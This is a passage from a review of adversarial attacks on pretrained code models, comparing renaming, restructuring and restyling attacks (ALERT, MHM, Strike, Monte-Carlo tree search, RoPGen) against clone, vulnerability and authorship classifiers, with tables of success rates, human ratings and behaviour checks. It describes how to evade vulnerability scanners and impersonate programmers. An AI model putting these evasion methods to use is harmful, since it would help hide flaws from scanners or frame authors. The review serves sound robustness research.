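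The comparison does not separate the effect of statement order from that of beam search. The order may contribute more, since beam search beat greedy search by only about one percentage point in Wen and colleagues' tests. BeamAttack is still much weaker than the random-name attacks. Against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, WIR-Random succeeds on 35.00% of pairs with about 250 queries, while BeamAttack succeeds on 22.43% with nearly 2,000.

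Changing the dataset can also reverse which model is more robust. ALERT succeeds more often against CodeBERT than against PLBART on BigCloneBench, but on Google Code Jam it succeeds more than five times as often against PLBART as against CodeBERT. A robustness ranking from one clone-detection dataset may therefore not hold on another.

### Human-written and model-written training code

Later researchers used several of the same attacks to test whether a model's training affects its robustness. In *Large Language Models as Robust Data Generators in Software Analytics*, first released in November 2024, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone pairs written either by people or by GPT-3. The results are mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have long since replaced GPT-3.

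The human-written pairs came from SemanticCloneBench, which has 1,000 true Java clone pairs based on Stack Overflow answers. The model-written code came from GPTCloneBench, whose creators asked GPT-3 for ten different implementations of each human fragment. GPTCloneBench pairs human code with GPT-3's versions, so Awal and colleagues paired GPT-3's versions with each other to get 948 pairs with no human code. They added non-clones and pairs of identical copies to these.

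| Target model | Training code | Clean accuracy | ALERT | BeamAttack | MHM | WIR-Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Human | 52% | 15.00% | 27.50% | 28.12% | 32.50% |
| CodeBERT | GPT-3 | 39% | 32.73% | 34.55% | 69.09% | 67.27% |
| CodeGPT | Human | 64% | 7.61% | 35.64% | 22.84% | 14.71% |
| CodeGPT | GPT-3 | 57% | 10.96% | 44.69% | 38.84% | 30.48% |
| PLBART | Human | 81% | 44.96% | 44.03% | 60.00% | 67.92% |
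| PLBART | GPT-3 | 69% | 86.48% | 74.47% | 94.79% | 90.07% |

In all 12 comparisons, success rates were higher against the models trained on GPT-3's code. However, the CodeBERT results are nearly meaningless, because a detector with 52% accuracy on a two-class task is hardly better than chance, and one with 39% is worse. The percentages for CodeBERT trained on GPT-3's code would also be consistent with a set of only 55 attacked pairs.

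PLBART is accurate enough that its results deserve some weight, and its gaps are large, at 22 to 42 points. But it was also less accurate when trained on GPT-3's code, so its correct answers may already have been easier to overturn. Each detector's test pairs also apparently came from the same source as its training pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training code from that of the programs under attack.

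### Smaller versions of the same models

In *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) tested whether shrinking models to run faster or on cheaper hardware makes them easier to attack. They used the same three models and three tasks as Du and colleagues, with the same classification datasets (BigCloneBench and OWASP), and applied four renaming attacks: ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random.

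They compressed each fine-tuned model in up to three ways. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, in this case as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. For both methods, Awal and colleagues chose settings that cost no more than 5% in accuracy, which allowed them to prune 40% of CodeBERT's weights for vulnerability detection and 45% for clone detection. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of the original "teacher". It minimises the loss

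L = −(1/n) Σᵢ softmax(pᵢ/T) · log(softmax(qᵢ/T)) · T²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's scores for program i, n is the number of training programs, and a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The distillation tool works only on encoders and only for classification, so CodeBERT was the only model they distilled.

All three compressed versions of CodeBERT kept an accuracy of at least 93% in clone detection and 98% in vulnerability detection. The success rates of attacks on them varied much more. Awal and colleagues give two different figures for the uncompressed model under MHM and WIR-Random, and the table shows both.

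| Task | Attack | Uncompressed | Pruned | Quantised | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | ALERT | 15.9% | 16.8% | 9.7% | 97.1% |
| Clone detection | BeamAttack | 20.5% | 21.1% | 8.2% | 95.3% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 24.1% or 34.1% | 35.5% | 33.3% | 95.7% |
| Clone detection | WIR-Random | 22.0% or 32.0% | 37.5% | 29.5% | 95.7% |
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 7.6% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 56.9% |
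| Vulnerability detection | BeamAttack | 7.0% | 15.8% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| Vulnerability detection | MHM | 47.6% or 67.6% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 83.8% |
| Vulnerability detection | WIR-Random | 40.9% or 50.9% | 58.2% | 44.1% | 72.3% |

Distillation reduces robustness by far the most. The distilled clone detector matches the original's 96% accuracy on unaltered programs, but every attack overturns at least 95% of its correct answers. The four attacks succeed almost equally often, which suggests that nearly any renaming is enough. Awal and colleagues think that the student may lose the finer details of the teacher's decision boundaries. The loss function would allow this, since the student is trained to match the teacher on ordinary programs, not on renamed ones. *MoEKD* (2026), which proposes distilling from a mixture of expert models, describes the same weakness in models distilled from a single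 source, even when the distillation method aims to preserve robustness.

The evidence on pruning and quantisation is less clear. Across all models, tasks and attacks, attacks succeeded less often against the pruned model than against the original in 12% of 36 comparisons, and less often against the quantised model in 22%. Most of the improvements from quantisation were in clone detection, where all three quantised models resisted ALERT and BeamAttack better than the originals did. In the same task, quantised CodeBERT also resisted MHM and WIR-Random better than the original only if the higher of the two figures for the uncompressed model is right for each attack. A study of clone detection using only ALERT would have found that quantisation improves robustness, while one using only MHM might have found the opposite.

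The tests on the uncompressed models also partly repeat Du and colleagues' experiment. Against CodeBERT, ALERT and BeamAttack came within about 3.5 percentage points of their earlier success rates on both tasks. MHM again made larger changes than ALERT, renaming 21.1% of identifiers in clone detection compared with 10.2%. But WIR-Random's success rate against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection more than doubled, from 18.17% to at least 40.9%. In clone detection, ALERT's success rate against CodeGPT rose from 6.59%, the lowest for any model in the earlier experiment, to 17.9%, the highest in the rerun. Using the same attacks and data removes many differences between studies, but one fine-tuned copy of each model is evidently not enough to rank the models reliably.

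## Human ratings and execution tests of the altered programs

If an edit changes what a program does, the model's new answer may be correct. For example, a vulnerability detector may be right to change its answer after an edit that adds or removes a flaw, but it is wrong to do so after a harmless renaming. The validity of attack success rates therefore depends on how many of the altered programs still behave as before. Few of the studies that report these rates ran any code to check this, and more of them asked people whether the altered programs looked natural.

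### Code for machines and code for readers

Yang and colleagues require natural names because they take a "dual-channel" view of code, in which a program serves both the machine that runs it and the developers who read it. Only the developers need meaningful names. They argue that an attack should preserve the program for both, because people still decide what goes into a codebase. They cite a finding that Eclipse and Mozilla reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions.

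*CodeAttack* (2022) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same idea. It treats code models as working in the human channel, so it does not require altered code to compile or run. It shows sample outputs from several attacks, including a method in which `public override void` has become `audiences revoked canceling`. The altered method is no longer valid code, so a model's error on it would not count as a robustness failure under the definition used here.

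Whether an attack also needs natural names depends on who will read the code. An attacker trying to slip a flaw into an open-source project has to get past its maintainers, who might well question a buffer called `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. If only an automatic scanner checks the code, the attacker can use any name that works, so testing the scanner only with natural names understates the risk.

Developers who test a model for ordinary use have a better reason to insist on natural code. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* that these developers should first fix the failures that everyday variation in code would cause. The researchers tested seven bug-repair systems and recorded when a behaviour-preserving edit changed the quality of the repair. Edits that developers judged unnatural caused 24.6%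 of these changes, clearly natural edits caused 52.4%, and developers disagreed about the rest. Leaving out the unnatural edits would make the systems look more robust, but most of the changes in repair quality would remain.

### What the raters saw

In ALERT's study, four raters compared 100 C snippets with versions altered by ALERT, MHM and MHM-NS, a variant of MHM that uses ALERT's names. Without knowing which attack had produced each version, they scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95. For MHM, Yang and colleagues give a mean of 2.18 in their introduction and 1.86 in their results, both far below ALERT's. MHM-NS scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so ALERT's advantage comes from its list of names, not its search.

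The design limits what these scores can show. Yang and colleagues used a statistical formula to choose the number of snippets, but four raters are too few to represent developers. They also used only snippets of at most 200 tokens that all three attacks had altered successfully. The scores may not apply to longer functions, which have more variables to rename and more context for a new name to clash with. The researchers highlighted the changed names, so the study measured whether people accept a change they are shown, not whether a reviewer would notice it. The question also combines whether a name is natural with whether it keeps the original meaning, although a natural name like `queue` can mean something slightly different from `buffer`.

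Tian and colleagues evaluated CODA with nearly the same design, again using four raters and highlighted changes. They took ten programs for each of 15 combinations of model and task and paired each program with its versions from three attacks, for 450 pairs. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, and CARROT, which inserts dead code, averaged 2.94. ALERT's score was about half a point higher than in its own study, so averages from different studies are not directly comparable.

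Duan and colleagues ran a larger study for Strike, in which 12 raters scored 330 pairs separately for naturalness and similarity to the original. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.679, just above the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. Strike scored well on naturalness and about as well as the renaming attacks on similarity, while CODA scored lower on both.

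CODA had matched ALERT in its own study. Duan and colleagues suggest that it scored lower in theirs because it disrupts the layout by inserting blocks of code from other programs, but Tian and colleagues describe CODA as borrowing only names. The other attacks that raters saw may better explain the lower scores. CODA's raters also saw CARROT's dead code, which could make almost anything else look natural, whereas Strike's raters compared CODA with renaming attacks and with insertions designed to look like a developer's work. In all three studies, the designers' own attack scored at or near the top.

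Tian and colleagues also claim that CODA's structural changes do not affect naturalness. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors that use program graphs, offers some support. All ten of its participants found the rewriting rules natural, although four would not themselves split a condition in two or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop. But they judged examples of each rule, and a function changed by several rules could look less natural than any single example.

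Le-Cong and colleagues found that developers were much less accepting of structural changes. They interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. From the interviews, they defined an edit as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its conventions. Ten other developers then applied this definition to 1,098 edits of Java programs. Five developers judged each edit, and they could see the surrounding method, file and project.

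At least four of the five raters judged about 58% of the edits natural and about 19% unnatural. For edits to whole statements, such as converting loops or swapping the branches of an `if`, the unnatural share was over 60%. This casts doubt on Tian and colleagues' claim, although the figure covers several kinds of edit that CODA does not make. Renaming with CodeBERT's suggestions, as ALERT does, was not always natural either. In one case it changed a parameter from `v` to `V`, which breaks Java's naming conventions.

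Even with a written definition, the developers' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. They spent an average of 15 to 18 seconds on each edit. Small differences between the ratings of two attacks are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Automatic measures of naturalness

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model to estimate naturalness. A common measure is cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at each token:

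H(c) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where the program c consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ and p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the earlier ones. Lower values mean more predictable code. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) uses cross-entropy to confirm that its 11 kinds of edit do not make code less natural.

Le-Cong and colleagues compared a similar measure, the relative change in cross-entropy between the original and the altered program, with their developers' judgements. They used the relative change because some code is unusual to begin with. The measure reached an AUC of 0.7, meaning it would rank a random natural edit above a random unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) instead uses a language model to score new names from 1 to 5 on how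 well they fit their role and whether an experienced programmer might use them. This is much cheaper than recruiting raters, but it again combines two questions in one score.

### Why most of the altered programs cannot be run

A natural-looking program may still behave differently from the original. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines an edit as behaviour-preserving if, for every possible input, both versions return the same value or raise the same exception and have the same effects on the outside world. If one version halts on an input, the other must too. Nobody can try every input, so in practice the paper accepts an edit if every test in the project's test suite gives the same result as before.

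Execution tests are hard to run on the usual datasets for clone and vulnerability detection. A function from QEMU depends on types, macros and other functions that the dataset leaves out, so it usually will not compile by itself. Testing it would require rebuilding the right version of QEMU around it, as well as inputs that reach the function and tests that check its results. The Java methods in BigCloneBench likewise lack their classes and libraries. The contest programs in the authorship data should be easier to test, because each is a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer. Tian and colleagues nevertheless report no execution tests for CODA on any task.

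Compiling the code is a weaker check, but it still catches errors. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) attacked 1,434 vulnerable C functions that a detector had correctly identified and that compile alone with a few standard headers. All of them still compiled after changes to comments or preprocessor directives, or after the insertion of a dead branch. Renaming is safe if done correctly, but only 1,303 functions (90.9%) still compiled after it. The paper counts the other 131 as failed attacks.

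### Strike's checks of behaviour

Duan and colleagues checked Strike's altered programs in two ways. The first was a set of static checks, which examine code without running it. An altered program had to pass these to count as a success. Each kind of edit had its own check, and a program could pass, fail or remain unverified.

| Edit | What the check requires | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
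| Inserting dead code | original statements unchanged; new lines do not assign to existing variables, call functions or redirect control | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Rewriting control structures | same conditions, bodies, side effects and loop updates | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering statements | same statements; a value's definition stays before its use | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming identifiers | every occurrence in scope changes; no clash with another name | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

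Rewriting control structures is the riskiest of the four edits, and renaming is the safest. The checks can miss some changes in behaviour. A new line such as `int first = *p;` assigns to no existing variable and calls no function, but it can crash the program if `p` is null. In vulnerability detection, that line could make a safe function vulnerable, so the detector's new answer would be correct. Two function calls that share no variables may also need to run in a fixed order, for instance if both write to the same file. Duan and colleagues present the checks as conservative evidence, not proof of equivalence.

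As a second check, Duan and colleagues ran the programs, but only for vulnerability detection. They used the Juliet test suite, although it is unclear whether all their reported results come from it. They put each altered function back into its original source file, changed nothing else, and compiled and ran the original and altered versions under the same conditions. For a vulnerable function, the altered version had to produce the same category of failure as the original. For a safe function, both versions had to finish normally and give the same output. They ran each original test three times and excluded it if the result varied.

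The researchers could get a reliable result for about 88% of the cases. In this group, between 98.39% and 98.78% of the altered programs kept their original result, depending on the target model. Strike's success rate in the group was 97.83% to 98.82% counting all attacks, and 96.35% to 97.62% counting only those that preserved the result. Changes in behaviour therefore explain very little of Strike's success on these programs.

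Duan and colleagues left the remaining 12% of cases out of the calculation, and some of these may be altered programs that did not compile. Even if all of them were counted as failed attacks, the confirmed success rate would still be high, at about 85% or 86%. However, the test covers only the inputs that Juliet supplies, and two versions of a program can produce the same category of failure while differing in other ways. It also provides no evidence about clone detection, where Duan and colleagues had to rely on static checks, ratings and embedding similarity.

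### Similar vectors do not mean the same behaviour

Embedding similarity, the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for two programs, is a popular substitute for running code because it works on any snippet. Duan and colleagues get each program's vector by averaging the vectors for all its tokens. In clone detection, the altered programs' average similarity to the originals ranged from 94.05% for CODA to 98.36% for BeamAttack, with Strike at 96.80%. Strike has an advantage on this measure because it uses the same kind of score to choose among its rewrites.

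A high score means that CodeBERT represents the two programs similarly, but they may still behave differently. Suppose an edit to the earlier function `last` changes `int pos = len - 1;` to `int pos = len;`. Nearly all the tokens stay the same, so the average would probably change very little. But the function now reads one place past the end of the array, which is the kind of flaw a vulnerability detector should find. Rewriting a loop without changing its behavior could easily lower the score more. CodeBERT is also one of the models that these attacks mislead, which makes it an odd choice for measuring similarity. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that neither similarity scores nor human ratings establish that two programs behave identically.

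### An independent audit of published edits

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) made the broadest independent check in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*. They found 28 publications that used 94 kinds of supposedly behaviour-preserving edit. Four of these publications had released code for several edits that work on C or C++, and Hort and colleagues implemented 39 kinds from those four. They applied each kind to functions from Devign, checked up to 20 of the results for each by hand, and found that 23 of the 39 could change a program's behaviour.

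One faulty edit moved a variable's declaration into a loop, roughly as follows:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { ... }
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) { ... }

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { ... }
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) { ... }
```

The second loop now uses a variable that exists only inside the first. This code would still parse, so an attack that discards only programs that do not parse would keep it. In another case, a renaming tool did not account for the assembly code inside some Devign functions. Hort and colleagues point out that many of the edits were written for other datasets, where such cases may not occur.

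The audit counted kinds of edit and rejected a kind for a single error, so its result does not mean that 59% of the altered programs were invalid. Hort and colleagues excluded tools with only one kind of edit, including ALERT and MHM. Some publications report that not all of their edits preserve a program's behavior. For example, *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) notes that one of its seven edits changes how a program handles errors.

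Hort and colleagues then applied the 16 edits that had passed their manual check to the Devign test functions, without searching for the most damaging ones. The predictions of PLBART and VulBERTa, another vulnerability detector, changed in 49% of cases. The edits that applied to every function altered only whitespace, comments or dead code. Invalid programs may inflate some attacks' success rates, but these detectors were unstable even under the checked edits.

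## Authorship attribution studies, where coding style is the evidence

If a rewrite preserves a program's behaviour, the correct answer in clone or vulnerability detection stays the same, and so should the prediction. This is less clear in authorship attribution, because contestants all solve the same problems and the behaviour of a contest program therefore gives almost no clue to its author. The clues are in habits such as naming, layout and the choice between `for` and `while`, which the attacks change.

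Some clues to authorship are very easy to remove. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier on layout alone, such as indentation and the placement of brackets. It identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, compared with about 0.5% by guessing. After an ordinary formatting tool tidied the code, the figure fell to 4.5%.

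### When is a changed prediction a mistake?

Suppose Alice writes `while` loops, prints with `printf` and calls her counters `cnt`, and Bob does none of these. If someone rewrites Alice's program entirely in Bob's style, a careful human expert would have no reason left to name Alice and might well name Bob, so it seems harsh to call a model faulty for reaching the same conclusion.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 robustness studies, which generally assume that a model's prediction should stay the same after any edit that preserves the code's behaviour. They note that such an edit can still affect the expected output in task-specific ways, and they call for test rules designed for each task. Authorship attribution seems to need such rules more than most tasks.

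The reply is that Alice still wrote the program, even if its style has changed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) take this view in *RoPGen*, where they train classifiers on restyled programs labelled with their original authors. This matters most where attribution has consequences. If a malware developer copies Bob's style and a court relies on a classifier that identifies Bob, he suffers just as much whether or not a human expert would have made the same mistake.

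The reply shows that the prediction is wrong, but not that a better model could have got it right. That depends on how much of the author's style survives the edit. When Li and colleagues test an existing attack, they allow it at most three edits per program to preserve the author's main habits. None of the studies described below asked people to identify who wrote the altered programs, so the size of the edits is the best available substitute for a human standard.

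### Tree search for evasion and impersonation

Quiring and colleagues tested both evasion, the untargeted form of attack, and impersonation, the targeted form.

The attack uses the classifier's score for every author but doesn't require knowing how the classifier works. It can make 36 kinds of edit to the code. Some swap loop types, change data types or replace C++ output commands with their C equivalents. Others copy the variable names, constants and type definitions that the target author tends to reuse.

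A single edit often leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, so a search that looks only one step ahead cannot tell which edit to choose. Quiring and colleagues therefore used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each node in the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is an edit. From a promising node, the search tries several sequences of up to five edits, sends the results to the classifier and records the scores at every node along the way. After a set number of rounds, it compares the possible first edits, applies the one whose later versions scored best on average, and repeats the process from the resulting program.

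For example, suppose that switching to a `while` loop leaves Bob's score at 0.10, but that the longer sequences beginning with this switch average 0.30. Adding a type definition raises the score to 0.14 at once, but the sequences that follow average only 0.18. A greedy search would add the type definition, whereas the tree search changes the loop. (These figures are invented.)

Quiring and colleagues attacked two authorship classifiers that predate pre-trained code models. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used vocabulary and syntax. The other was a recurrent network that used only vocabulary. The data were 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, written by 204 authors who each solved the same eight problems. The researchers trained each classifier on seven problems and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. Before the attack, the random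 forest was 90.4% accurate and the recurrent network was 88.4% accurate.

| Attack | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Impersonation, with two files by the target author | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Impersonation, without such files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The impersonation figures cover 20 authors, each imitating the other 19. *SHIELD*, another attack on Google Code Jam programs, reached a similar evasion rate of over 98.5% against six attribution methods, using code from 200 programmers.

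Most successful evasions affected fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Against the random forest, a few changes such as extra `include` lines, which load libraries, were often enough. An expert would be unlikely to change their mind about an author because of an unused library, so many of these errors look like faults in the classifier. Impersonation took more work, but usually affected no more than ten lines.

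Quiring and colleagues ran every altered program on the contest's test input, and the output never changed, but this does not prove that the altered programs are equivalent to the originals. For example, one edit replaces a C++ string, which can grow, with a fixed-size array that a long enough input would overflow. They also gave 15 computer science students and professionals six files each and asked which three the attack had modified. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

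Quiring and colleagues point out that evasion does not make a programmer anonymous. Anonymity would require a group of authors who all seem equally likely to have written the program. After a successful evasion, the true author may still be second on the classifier's list, and an investigator who checks the top five names would see theirs.

### An attack that needs only the predicted name

Tree search depends on the classifier's scores. When Quiring and colleagues attacked a substitute classifier they had trained, then tried the results on the real random forest, impersonation succeeded only 52% of the time. *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed for this harder setting, in which the real classifier returns only an author's name.

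The attackers' substitute for the real classifier is a neural network that learns which paths through a program's syntax tree are typical of each author. Because the attackers own the substitute, they can compute its gradients. They use these to estimate how far each of 37 kinds of edit would shift the attribution towards another author, and apply the best one. They then test the edited program on the real classifier and repeat the process if the attack has failed.

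Liu and colleagues tested six classifiers on code by 1,600 programmers, again from Google Code Jam. The attack misled the classifiers more than 30% of the time in every setting and more than 60% when the goal was evasion. It worked better when the substitute model and the real classifier were trained on more of the same programmers. An attacker therefore needs samples of other people's code, which are easy to find in contest solutions and open-source projects.

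Liu and colleagues also compared their attack with Quiring and colleagues' tool, giving both access to a random forest's scores. With 204 programmers, the two were about equal at evasion, at 90.13% and 88.79%. With 1,600, Liu and colleagues' attack did better, at 80.80% against 75.34% for evasion and 64.66% against 55.10% for impersonation.

Heavy rewriting without guidance was much less effective. On a sample of 100 programs, applying every available edit misled the classifier 22.46% of the time, randomly chosen edits 12.64%, and Stunnix, a commercial tool that scrambles names, 5.60%. A few well-chosen edits can defeat the classifier, even though it can still recognise a program that looks very different from the original.

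Liu and colleagues then retrained two classifiers on altered programs by 250 programmers, keeping the true authors as labels. As the share of altered programs rose to 60%, the random forest's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from about 90% to about 50%, and the recurrent classifier's fell from nearly 100% to about 70%. Each author's work appeared in several other people's styles, which made style a less useful guide to who wrote an unaltered program.

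### RoPGen and training on restyled code

RoPGen uses a more elaborate form of the same kind of retraining. Li and colleagues describe coding style with 23 attributes, including how a programmer forms names, where they declare variables, which loops they prefer and how deeply they nest statements. The attributes exclude layout because formatting tools change it easily.

To impersonate Bob, their attack measures these attributes in Alice's program and in a few of Bob's, then changes those that differ in Alice's program to match Bob's typical values. To evade attribution, it imitates the author whose style it estimates would require changing the most lines, on the assumption that more changes leave less of the original style. The attack does not query the classifier while editing. It took 1.5 seconds per program, compared with 2,417 seconds for Quiring and colleagues' tree search.

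The defence restyles every training program to imitate each of the other authors and keeps the true author's label. It also makes smaller style changes and uses the results to train parts of the network separately. With u for a program from the enlarged training set, u′ for a program with small changes, and v and v′ for their true authors, the loss is

L = ℓ(N(θ, u), v) + Σⱼ ℓ(N(θⱼ, u′), v′)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, N(θ, ·) is the full network and each θⱼ keeps only a fraction of the nodes in every layer. In one of the experiments there were three such partial networks, each with at least 80% of the nodes. The aim is to stop the full network from depending on a few features.

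Li and colleagues tested two classifiers, DL-CAIS and PbNN, neither of which is a pre-trained code model. DL-CAIS feeds the output of a recurrent network into a random forest, and PbNN learns from paths in the syntax tree. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage before and after RoPGen training.

| Dataset (authors) | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
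| Code Jam, C++ (204) | DL-CAIS | 88.2 → 92.1 | 94.8 → 15.0 | 43.9 → 3.4 |
| Code Jam, C++ (204) | PbNN | 84.8 → 67.6 | 95.0 → 35.0 | 36.8 → 6.3 |
| GitHub, C (67) | DL-CAIS | 79.9 → 84.9 | 75.0 → 12.4 | 24.3 → 1.3 |
| GitHub, C (67) | PbNN | 76.7 → 79.7 | 42.7 → 11.6 | 18.4 → 7.2 |
| Code Jam, Java (74) | DL-CAIS | 98.5 → 98.5 | 66.3 → 10.9 | 17.7 → 0.7 |
| Code Jam, Java (74) | PbNN | 86.2 → 83.6 | 60.3 → 25.0 | 21.0 → 0.6 |
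| GitHub, Java (40) | DL-CAIS | 88.4 → 90.0 | 45.0 → 4.2 | 45.1 → 0.3 |
| GitHub, Java (40) | PbNN | 95.4 → 86.1 | 64.5 → 25.7 | 74.6 → 18.0 |

On the GitHub Java programs, Li and colleagues report a higher success rate for impersonation than for evasion, even though every successful impersonation is also an evasion. The two rates are not directly comparable because they calculate the evasion rate over correctly classified programs and the impersonation rate over all test programs. The evasion attack also imitates only one author, who may not be the easiest to imitate.

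These results help show whether a changed prediction is a fault. Restyling misled DL-CAIS on 94.8% of the Code Jam C++ programs it had classified correctly, but on only 15.0% after RoPGen training. The retrained classifier could recognise so many authors only because the restyled programs still contained evidence of who wrote them, so in most of these cases the original classifier failed to use evidence that was there. The tree-search attack evaded DL-CAIS 45.2% of the time with a single edit, which is an even clearer fault.

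The defence is much weaker against attacks unlike those used in its training. Against tree search limited to three edits, it reduced the evasion rate against DL-CAIS on the C++ contest programs only from 87.7% to 58.3%. In an ablation by Li and colleagues, training on restyled programs alone reduced the success rate of their own evasion attack to 15.8%, almost as low as with the full method, but left that of tree search at 80.6%. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from training on the same kind of restyling that the attack uses. The defence also reduced PbNN's accuracy on unmodified C++ contest programs by 17 percentage points.

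### Pre-trained models and edits written by GPT-4

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* evaluates pre-trained code models on about 12,000 programs by 463 developers in six datasets. Three datasets come from Google Code Jam, two from GitHub and one from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. The models averaged 96% accuracy on the Google Code Jam and GitHub datasets. They averaged 67% on the LeetCode dataset, which has 4,753 solutions by 198 authors in six languages.

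Authors are harder to identify on LeetCode partly because solutions there are short and often similar. For an exercise that asks whether a number is a power of two, most people submit the same fast solution, which leaves little room for personal style. An attack on such a program may therefore have little stylistic evidence to remove.

The researchers ran the attacks on LeetCode because the site can test whether a solution still works. They took the 4,072 programs that at least one pre-trained model had attributed correctly and gave each to GPT-4o with 28 prompts. Each prompt specified one kind of edit, such as changing the naming style, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, moving statements into a new function or removing comments.

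LeetCode accepted 47,716 of the 114,016 results (41.85%). Some of the others may have been "NA", which many prompts told GPT-4o to return if the edit did not apply, and which LeetCode would presumably reject as a solution. A parser then checked that each edit applied to the original program, and that GPT-4o had made it correctly and changed nothing else. This left 35,498 altered programs, an average of about nine per original.

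The table gives the success rates of these edits. The last column includes only programs that all the pre-trained models had attributed correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy on LeetCode | Success rate | Success rate on shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.72% | 10.96% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.64% | 11.22% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.83% | 13.40% |
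| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.92% | 11.77% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.42% | 16.05% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.74% | 19.20% |
| PbNN | not given | 32% | 42.18% | not given |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.57% | not given |

The two ContraBERT models are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with further pre-training on altered programs. The researchers lacked the memory to fine-tune all of Code Llama, so they trained a number of parameters equal to only 0.24% of its total. They suggest that this may explain its poor result.

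The most effective edits included changing loops and functions, removing comments or unused code, and adding print statements. These edits also changed the most lines. Removing comments, for example, would take evidence away from a human expert too, particularly when the author comments heavily. Some successful attacks may therefore reflect missing evidence more than a weakness in the model.

### Are the smaller models really harder to fool?

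The paper concludes that smaller models are more robust, but it also raises an objection to this conclusion. Each model was tested only on altered versions of programs it had attributed correctly, so the number of altered programs differs between models. DeepSeek-Coder attributed more programs correctly than CodeBERT, and the extra ones were probably harder, with less distinctive styles. Correct answers on such programs should be easier to overturn, so a more accurate model could look less robust simply because its test was harder.

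The last column of the table removes this problem. The researchers describe the result as consistent with the original finding, and UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder are still the easiest of the six to fool, but by much smaller margins. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-Coder was 10.9 points higher than against CodeBERT in the first comparison and 5.8 points higher in the second. For UniXcoder, the gap shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.7. About half of DeepSeek-Coder's apparent disadvantage, and nearly two thirds of UniXcoder's, came from the choice of programs.

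The remaining difference may have little to do with size. The four small models are closely related, so they provide closer to one independent observation than four. The larger models also differ from them in architecture, pre-training and how much code they can process at once.

The paper's own explanation is based on which parts of the code each model uses. An analysis of the models' gradients suggested that the small models use many kinds of token, while UniXcoder relies heavily on identifiers and Code Llama on keywords. If an edit changes one kind of token, a model that uses many kinds can still use the others. This explanation is plausible for edits that only remove comments, but the median edit in the study affected 11 of the 14 kinds of token it distinguished, so most edits left few kinds untouched.

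The test also applied one edit at a time and did not search for the most damaging combination. An attacker who could try all nine or so versions of a program would succeed more often than the table suggests. ALERT, which does search, was far more successful in the same study. On the Google Code Jam files used in earlier sections, ALERT and CODA both misled GraphCodeBERT considerably more often than they misled CodeBERT, although the two models are almost level in the GPT-4o test. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT may be somewhat less sensitive than DeepSeek-Coder to an ordinary change of style, but that gives their users little protection against a deliberate attack.

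## Transfer attacks and tests on newer code models

ALERT, CODA and Strike all need many queries and the target model's confidence scores, but a transfer attack needs neither. The attacker alters programs to fool a source model, such as CodeBERT, that runs on their own computer, then submits each program to the target once. If this works, keeping a newer model private gives it little protection, and the weaknesses of old, free models still matter after developers have stopped using them.

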